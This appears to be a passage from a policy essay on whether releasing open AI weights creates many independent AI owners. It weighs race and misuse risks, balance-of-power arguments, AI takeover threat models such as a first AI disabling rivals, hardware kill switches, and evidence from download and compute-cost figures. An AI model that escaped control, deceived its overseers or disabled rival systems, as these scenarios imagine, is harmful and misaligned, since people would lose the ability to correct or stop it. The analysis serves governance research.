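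In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, called releasing large models' weights "crazy" because people can fine-tune the models for harmful purposes. He later said at the Las Vegas conference that he had opposed open weights, but that the fight was lost and the barrier to access had gone. Hinton and Amodei mostly worry about a reckless owner who uses a model for a cyberattack or to make a virus. Neither argues that people who download models would drive a race. Bostrom argued that openness would intensify a race, but among developers.

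### Whether an ageing copy can compete

A downloaded model stays the same while the best models improve, so its owner might soon pose little threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues this in an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He imagines that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release a model as good as the best one from February 2027. By then, in his scenario, "an army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military, and would probably catch any terrorists who used the released model. The essay replies that this would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone or in time. It also puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about six months but is more hopeful, because the closed models, if they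 are safe, can help people prepare during that time.

This exchange is about whether strong AI can protect people from the misuse of weaker AI. In a race, it matters more whether the owner of an old model puts pressure on anyone else, which depends on what the model has to beat.

Sometimes a released model has to outcompete other AI before its owner needs restraining. A trading firm with last year's model will tend to lose money to firms with this year's, and once it has dropped out of the market, nobody needs to restrain it. Some of Critch's stories also require owners who can improve their AI, so a fixed copy would not be enough. In Production Web 1a, a firm uses its software to upgrade the original, and in 1d the DAOs start their own research programmes.

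But sometimes the model only has to beat people. If it can keep a company's accounts more cheaply than an accountant, it can still do so after a better model comes out. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment requires only that. An old model could also be good enough for an automatic retaliation system like those in Flash War, and its age might make a malfunction more likely.

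Old downloaded models would matter more if everyone else stopped using AI than if developers only stopped training it. If all developers agreed to stop training better models but people could still use existing ones, owners of downloaded models couldn't break the agreement unless they had the means to train, and they would remain as far behind as before. If governments shut down the hosted models as well, a second-rate downloaded model could become the best AI available, and firms that obeyed the order would have to compete with firms that secretly kept using it. Bostrom's six-month pause is a halt in training, while the shutdown that officials consider in Production Web 1c is a halt in use, which open weights would make much harder to enforce.

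Owners who can run newly released models can replace an old one every few months without training anything. The timeline in Lambert's lecture slides lists GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. But these replacements come from a few developers, which governments can find and regulate. If those developers stopped publishing, owners would keep their existing models and begin to fall behind. They might avoid this if a downloaded model became good enough at AI research to design its own successor, but they would still need the computing power to train it.

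## The view that many owners protect against concentrated power

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Nvidia's copy lists the first 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think relying on a few closed models would be more dangerous. Bostrom quotes a similar argument that Elon Musk made in 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI. Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have an "AI superpower".

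### Who signed, and what they sell

Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter's signatories on the first day, and that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* later reported that OpenAI had quietly signed, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted OpenAI among 32 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, listed more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic had not signed, and Amodei answered the letter separately.

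Many of the signatories make money when more people run open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models for paying customers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, many of which would otherwise have to buy AI from closed developers. Bostrom described this motive in 2017, writing that a company can profit from giving a product away if it owns a "complementary asset", meaning one that becomes more valuable as the product spreads.

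The signatories may be right despite these interests, as Anthropic may be despite its own, but the interests make the 270 signatures weak evidence about safety. Google and OpenAI signed even though they mainly sell access to closed models, but signing didn't commit either of them to publish anything. Not all the signatories want every model to be open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

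### Single points of failure

The signatories argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail without outsiders noticing. If a few such models do most of the world's work, each becomes a single point of failure, and its breakdown would bring down everything that depends on it. The Fable 5 suspension showed that one order could switch off a model everywhere. That is reassuring to someone worried about runaway AI, but a hospital that relied on the model would have lost it over an unrelated dispute.

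Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, makes a broader case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. Her main worry is a single organisation controlling the most powerful AI. People inside it would compete for that control, and the most ruthless would often win. Outsiders would have strong reasons to attack or blackmail it. Fewer people would be looking for signs that its AI was deceiving them than in a whole industry. Countries with nuclear weapons might attack first if they thought a rival was about to take over, so an attempt to create a singleton could start a war even if the singleton itself would have kept the peace.

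In this account, the other owners protect everyone partly by watching for problems. Duettmann notes that the public has often found faults in released models that the developers' own testers missed. The owners also compete, so customers can leave a supplier that abuses its position. Finally, a firm with its own copy of a model can refuse a supplier's new terms, just as Cursor could keep Kimi K2.5 regardless of Moonshot's view of SpaceX.

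Customers of hosted models can also report faults and, if there are several suppliers, switch between them. With open weights, owners can also study a model's internals and keep using it against the developer's wishes. But this means they can ignore a justified request to stop using it.

Duettmann claims less than her title might suggest. She wants people to study multipolar worlds as seriously as they study the alternative, but says she isn't trying to prove that multipolar worlds are safer or more likely. She also lists their dangers, including cheap biological and cyber weapons.

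### One superintelligence or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further in a draft, *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might then survive as small states do, by joining a coalition with stronger partners. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively favour a multipolar world, but caution that a long war between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it.

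The argument depends on the systems being independent. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With ten copies of one model, it is still 10%. Bostrom had raised this problem in 2017, calling the idea that several AIs of similar strength might keep each other in check "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. AIs built from the same template could all have the same flaw, and openness makes a common template more likely because developers can reuse each other's work.

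He also doubted that a balance among AIs would protect people. He pointed out that competition among many *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species alive at the time. AIs could also interact in ways nobody intended, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. And if having several AIs were safer, one developer could build them all and match their abilities evenly, although they might then share flaws.

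One reply is that closed AI has a common template too. If three companies serve the whole economy, a flaw in one company's model reaches a third of it. This is fair, but it supports having more developers. Ten thousand firms running versions of Kimi K2.5 would have far fewer than ten thousand independent designs among them, and a dozen closed developers might provide more of the variety that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument depends on. Open release adds to that variety mostly when it enables new developers to train models that differ substantially from the original.

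Bostrom describes a world in which a balance of power among AIs would work. The AIs there have different goals, and none can seize control, alone or with allies. They compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, as companies do. But he doubts that this would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. Otherwise, people might be like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, hoping that the great power they had joined would win.

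A balance can also fail before it is established. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that tries to disable every later one, and find that it succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A second AI that is 15 days behind will be ready on day 18 and survive, but one that is 60 days behind won't. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AI wins even when there is no lag at all. So even if openness shortened the lag to nothing, several powers could coexist only if defence were fast enough.

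### Defenders with the same tools

The letter's signatories say defenders need models comparable to the attackers', for example in cybersecurity. Hugging Face had this need when closed models' safeguards hampered its investigation of the July break-in. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a reprint of a CNBC report. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the switch let the company contain the attack "very quickly".

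This example supports the signatories, since the attack came from a closed developer's own agents and an open model helped to stop it. But Hugging Face needed a model whose safeguards wouldn't block its work, and publishing the weights is only one way to provide that. A closed developer could verify its customers' identities and relax the safeguards for security teams, although each team would then have to get permission, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

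Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They compare two ways of dealing with dangerous AI: nonproliferation, which tries to keep it out of the wrong hands, and resilience, which prepares society to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever makes them. They had already recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the institute. They think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and AI has none as hard to get around as enriched uranium. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, nonproliferation would fail, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

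Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from software, where free programs have for years found security holes far faster than any person could. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

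Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why places such as rural hospitals are so exposed. Suppose an attacker and a defender can each afford to find one hole in a large system. The defender is safe only if both find the same one, which is unlikely. A defender who can afford to find nearly all the holes can stop most attacks. So a powerful bug-finding model that anyone can download might make a large bank safer and a rural hospital less safe, unless someone pays for the hospital's defences.

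Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have not invested enough in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among numerous agencies, whereas restricting a few AI companies may require only an order from the president. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, agrees that nonproliferation won't work, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she criticises open-source advocates who stop there. She argues that if AI that could cause a catastrophe will spread anyway, people need to build other defences before the strongest models' abilities become widely available.

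### When attack is cheaper

Security teams can fix software vulnerabilities in days, but they can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities that way. Bostrom's example of a cheap microorganism is therefore the hardest case for this view, because however many responsible owners there are, they may not be able to offset the harm done by one who releases it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker who has a design still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each of these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Such measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

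Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make the attack itself less effective. His programme, d/acc, stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" and means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In his first essay on it, from 2023, he warned that AI might be an exception to the rule that technology is good for humanity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Air filters are already slowing the virus when people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities are due within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are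 infected, and the pandemic is over within two months.

These replies show that biological defence is possible, but most of the measures don't depend on open-weight models. Air filters work equally well whoever owns the AI, and DNA screening is itself a chokepoint, which governments would impose on suppliers of DNA instead of suppliers of AI. These defences are worth building under any release regime, and they might eventually make it safe to publish models that are too dangerous now. Until they exist, the prospect of them doesn't justify publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable rule for software bugs but a risky one for pandemics.

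Buterin largely accepts this. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI without improving defences. He says they risk either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector taking permanent control where attack is easier than defence.

### Many owners and a race

People who hold this view can accept that open release makes the world more multipolar, because many owners cause a multipolar failure only if they cannot restrain each other or protect themselves. If the owners can detect a dangerous owner, withstand its attacks and do business without it, adding more owners may reduce the total danger.

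This argument addresses the risk of a reckless owner better than the risk of a race between owners. In Critch's Production Web, the competition that protects customers from a monopolist also puts any firm that refuses to automate at a disadvantage, which pushes all the firms towards the same bad outcome.

Duettmann suggests that personal AIs could make cooperation much easier by finding people with compatible goals, negotiating terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. She cites research by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. Such programs might cooperate where people wouldn't, because each could verify what the other was going to do. In principle, a thousand firms could then agree to slow down together. But each firm would have to know that its rivals were actually running the code it had read, and a rival with a private copy of a model could easily run something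 else.

Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defences. In response, he would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so no country or company could get an exemption.

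The switch would work on open-weight models as well as closed ones, because it controls the hardware. It would not apply to consumer computers, so people could still run small models at home. It would give three organisations control over most of the world's AI, which conflicts with the programme's aim of decentralisation, though they could use that control only to stop everyone at once. Armies might be the hardest to include. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armies from any safety rules they pass, and he thinks armies are the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

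## The view that rival developers, states and rented models already supply the owners

One view is that open release adds few independent AI owners that matter, because competing companies, governments and customers of hosted models would fill the roles in multipolar failure scenarios anyway. The arguments for this view are scattered, mostly in writing on other subjects, such as national security or the cost of computing. By contrast, people who fear open release and people who welcome it mostly agree that it greatly increases the number of independent owners.

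### Other ways to become an owner

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes open-weight models as one of five developments that could put capable AI in more hands. The others are small models that cost little to train, models that their makers hide from regulators, add-ons that make existing models more capable, and training spread across scattered computers. Theft and distillation could also add owners. The table covers the routes that people already use openly.

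| Route | Owner | Who can cut the owner off |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to sell | A rival developer | Its government, but no other developer |
| Training a model for the state | A government or army | Nobody outside that state |
| Running a closed model on a state's own network | A government or army | The developer can withhold later versions, and may or may not be able to do more |
| Renting a hosted model or an agent built on one | Firms and individuals | The developer, at any time |
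| Running agent software at home that calls a hosted model | Firms and individuals | The developer, though the software can call another model instead |

In the simplest case, the owners are rival developers. None of them can stop another, and a race needs only two developers that each refuse to stop unless the other does. Governments could stop them, but more than one government would have to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Only developers in the United States and China ran their agents on their own proprietary models.

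The third row comes from a court case. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, arguing that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if it thought the military had crossed its "red lines" (Engadget, *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no such power, and that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company can neither see how the military uses it nor shut it down (Axios, *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, 2026). Each side had a legal reason to make its claim, but if Anthropic is right, the Pentagon was an uncontrolled owner of a model that nobody can download.

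Such an owner still needs the developer's consent to get the next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that one of the judges at a hearing in May said AI would be "totally different" in three months. A state can also change suppliers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining the staff takes much longer.

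Open release does make it easier for states to run their own models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on an isolated network without negotiating a usage policy or dealing with OpenAI. This matters most to governments without a strong domestic developer.

### Amodei's two fears

In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei responded on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He writes that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer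 trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones in these cases, because developers lose control of the copies. He still rejects the ban, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

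Amodei proposes three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants it to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Finally, he wants safety testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

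He accepts much of the open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and wants testing to settle such questions.

The White House adviser David Sacks was among the critics who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, so rejecting it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. But he supports chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would both help the company by holding back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. Still, his point about states doesn't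 depend on his motives, since an army that trains its own model has no need to publish it.

Amodei's post supports the third view only in part. He most fears one state dominating the others, which is a unipolar disaster. His argument does cover stories such as Critch's Flash War, where two states build their own systems. But his second fear is about the kind of owner that open release creates. He also says little about American releases, which could help a weaker state get started even if they would not put it ahead of the United States.

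### Cheaper training

Even if nobody published any weights, the number of organisations able to train a given model would grow. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

performance = A(H(investment))

H is the number of computing operations a dollar buys, and it rises as chips get cheaper. A is the performance gained per operation, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms. As both rise, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can afford it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

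Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. Suppose a model costs $400 million to train today. At that rate, a company with $25 million could train an equally capable model in two years, and a research group with $100,000 could do so in about six. But after two years, the first developer could use another $400 million to do training that would cost $6.4 billion today. Leading developers also tend to raise their budgets. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and that of GPT-4 three years later at up to a reported $100 million.

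The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task leaves little room for improvement. Once software reads handwriting almost perfectly, a better model is hardly more useful, and everyone else catches up. If much office work is like that, thousands of firms could eventually train models good enough to replace their staff. But in contests such as trading or litigation, a small advantage can win most of the rewards, so the leaders may continue to dominate.

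If the weights were published, the company with $25 million in the example would have the model now, and so would people who could never afford to train one. Pilz and colleagues' argument shows that withholding weights won't keep a capability scarce forever, but they think the years gained are valuable because governments and leading developers can use them to prepare defences.

### Expensive answers

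Pilz and colleagues explain how owners could multiply without open release. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a reason open release might create fewer owners than people expect. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which takes more computing power with every use. If progress comes mainly from this, a person who downloads the weights still has to pay for the computing power that produces most of the performance.

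Ord uses a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of computing per answer

Using 100 times as much compute on each answer makes a model perform as if it had received about 25 times as much training. An owner who can't afford the extra compute gets none of that gain.

He also gives an approximate formula for the total computing a model uses, which, without the later stages of training, is

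total = ND + dNI

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, d the number of questions people ask, and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4 he suggests N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³, so training takes 10²⁵ units and each answer takes 10¹⁵. A firm that asks a billion questions uses 10²⁴ units on answers. If it downloads a free model, it avoids the training, which is about 91% of the total. If each answer needs 100 times as many tokens, the firm uses 10²⁶ units on answers, and training is only about 9% of the total.

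Someone who asks a thousand questions saves nearly all the cost in both cases. Expensive answers would therefore hold back a firm that wants to automate its whole business more than a small group that wants help with one attack. They would make open weights less likely to lead to a race, but would do less to stop them from leading to a reckless owner.

Ord's conclusion also depends on when developers use the extra computing. If they use it during training, to produce long answers for the next model to learn from, the weights will contain the improvement and a download will be worth more again.

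Ord returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which compared the cost of AI agents with that of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. On the tasks where each agent was most economical, work that would take a person an hour cost from 40 cents to $40. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. Ord warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high.

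Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that such costs don't last. It estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Better chips account for part of the fall, and they also make models people have already downloaded cheaper to run. Newer, smaller models account for another part, but they help owners of open weights only if someone publishes them. Ord's argument is therefore weaker for capabilities that are a year or two old than for the newest ones.

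### Self-run agents and rented models

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that runs an AI agent on its user's computer, with access to files, email and other accounts. The model behind it doesn't have to be open source. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) reports that OpenClaw can send its requests to different hosted models, including GPT and Gemini, and works much the same with any of them. By May 2026, five months after its first version, it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

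The number of people using OpenClaw is uncertain. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet in late March, but one person can run several copies. The problem is worse on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz got into its database and found only 17,000 human owners (*Hacking Moltbook*). Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that activity on the OpenClaw project and its public library of add-ons was falling by the middle of the year.

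Even so, thousands of people became owners of autonomous agents within months, without having to download a model. Companies are doing the same with commercial products. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their companies were at least experimenting with agents. Almost all of the 30 agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Open release still plays some part in the supply of rented models. In late February 2026, Chinese models handled 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, with demand driven by OpenClaw users, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026). Moonshot earned more from its Kimi K2.5 model in 20 days than it had earned in all of 2025, according to the same newsletter. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, other companies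 can host it too, which gives customers more suppliers even if they never download the weights themselves.

### Whether a provider would switch its customers off

The best objection to this view is that a developer can switch off a rented model, so its customers remain under some control even though they may be numerous and make their own decisions. If half a million agents depend on three American companies, those companies, or the US government, could stop most of them in an afternoon. Staufer and colleagues worry about this dependence because one provider's failure could affect so many products, but it would also help someone trying to halt a runaway process.

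Competition might deter a provider from using this power, but it did not stop Anthropic from angering its customers. On 4 April 2026 the company stopped them from running OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), and OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to save computing capacity, and that anyone willing to pay for each use could keep using Claude. The episode shows that a provider will restrict customers who cost too much, but it is little evidence of whether one would give up profitable customers for the sake of safety.

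The customers could also switch to an open-weight model, either through a hosting company or on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) had explained how a week earlier, and the change takes a few commands and settings. A provider that cuts off an agent for safety reasons therefore loses the income, while the agent may be running on a competitor's model the same day. This gives each provider a reason to leave its own customers connected, even if all the providers would prefer a general halt.

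A government can remove providers' fear of losing customers by ordering every provider in its territory to stop at once. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of a government order, despite any such fear. An order like this would not apply to providers abroad, and it would come too late if the economy already depended on the agents, as in Critch's Production Web.

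## How many capable owners open release adds

No public register lists the people who run downloaded models, so the evidence on how many capable owners open release adds is indirect. Most of it concerns downloads.

To matter in a multipolar failure scenario, an owner needs a copy of the weights and hardware that can run them. In most scenarios it also has to use the model heavily, since someone who asks a few questions a day puts no pressure on competitors. The model also has to be good enough for the work, which sometimes means close to the capability of the strongest existing models. Each added condition leaves fewer owners and less evidence about how many there are.

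### From downloads to people

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade body. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion. CCPIT says Alibaba's figure is a running total for all platforms, including China's ModelScope, while Hugging Face counts only its own traffic. Fortune (2026) attributes the same 3 billion to the previous six months alone, which would be a much stronger claim. China's industry ministry puts all Chinese open models at more than 10 billion downloads by July, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

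*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only 942 million Qwen downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. It tracked about 1,500 language models that produce text and left out other kinds, such as the embedding models that search engines use to compare documents. It also removed suspicious spikes from the older data. So the total for one model family can differ by a factor of two or three depending on which dates, websites and kinds of model someone includes.

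These totals count requests rather than people, since Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server that holds the model files. Many software companies test their products automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, and each test may download the model again. A company whose tests download it 100 times a day would add about 3,000 downloads a month. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b that Casper and colleagues report could come from a thousand such companies or from 3 million people who each downloaded the model once.

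The counts can also be too low. Lambert and Brand point out that a large company may download a model once, store it on its own network and never download it again. Cloud services do the same, and may serve thousands of customers from one stored copy. A bank that ran most of its business on a downloaded model would be the kind of owner the failure stories describe, but it might appear in the statistics as a single download.

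Growth in total downloads is therefore weak evidence that the number of owners is growing. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users nearly doubled in 2025, to 13 million. The periods don't match exactly, but the average user's scripts are probably downloading far more files than before. The number of users is the closest available figure to a count of owners, though some users never run a model, and people can download most models without an account.

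Most downloads are also of models too small to matter here. Among models whose size is known, those with under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. Many of the smallest do a single job, such as sorting messages into categories. Even on Lambert and Brand's narrower list, models with under 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models together had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Models of that size can run on a laptop and summarise an email, but they couldn't manage a company.

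### Modified versions

Modified versions, or derivatives, are somewhat better evidence, because someone has to make and upload each one. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 300,000, according to Fortune. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in all.

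One party can publish many derivative models. Wallstreetcn reports that Nvidia and AMD each uploaded more than 200 models in seven months, many of them existing models adapted to their own chips. The third-largest family of derivatives in Hugging Face's count comes from Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-tune form. Lambert and Brand try to correct for this by excluding repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, but say spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

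Hardly anyone uses most of the resulting models. By the summer, Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models, and 85.6% of them had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. About 44,000 models, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, found that South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 864 of them built on Qwen. Even if every model had a different publisher, that would be fewer than 2,000 publishers in a country with a large technology industry. The count leaves out private versions, which may matter more. A firm that tunes a model for its own accounting department has no reason to upload it, and Cursor built Composer 2 on a Kimi model without telling anyone.

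### What it takes to run a large model

The largest open models are far too big for most people who download them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a reported 2.8 trillion weights. A computer has to hold all of them in memory, and the space they take up depends on how precisely it stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The published 4-bit version takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It is larger partly because its storage format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights.

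| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 120 billion | about 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at 8 bits per weight | 120 gigabytes | 2,800 gigabytes |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 60 gigabytes | 1,400 gigabytes |
| Size of the published file | 65 gigabytes | 1,560 gigabytes |
| Chips with 80 gigabytes needed to hold the file | 1 | 20 |

Many very large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. This reduces the computing needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different weights.

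Enough memory to hold the file is only the minimum, since a model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and more for each additional user. vLLM is a common program for running models, and its developers call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Kimi K3, and several machines of that size for heavy traffic. *State of Open Source AI*, a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The report calls Kimi K3 open but says most people who have a copy can't run it.

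Suppose each of these chips rents for about $4 an hour. Running gpt-oss-120b on one chip all year would cost about $35,000, which a small company or a determined individual could afford. Running Kimi K3 for a year would cost about $280,000 on eight chips and $2.2 million on 64. The cost for Kimi K3 is probably higher, because it needs newer chips, but a large company, a university or almost any government could still afford it.

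At the same rate, eight chips would cost $768 for one day, so a small group with a single harmful purpose might be able to afford a model that it could never run for a whole year. It would have to rent the chips from a cloud company that knew who was paying, though. A user could also compress the weights further, or keep most of them in ordinary memory and wait much longer for each answer. That might be enough to answer a few questions about a weapon, but not to automate a department of a firm.

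Capable owners need more than money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, rates possible attackers separately on their finances, infrastructure and technical skill, because a group can be strong in one and weak in another. The same is true of firms. A supermarket chain could easily pay for 64 chips, but it may have no employees who can make them work as one machine.

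### Customers of a host

A firm can rent Kimi K3 from a host instead of running the model itself. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host such models, and says that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

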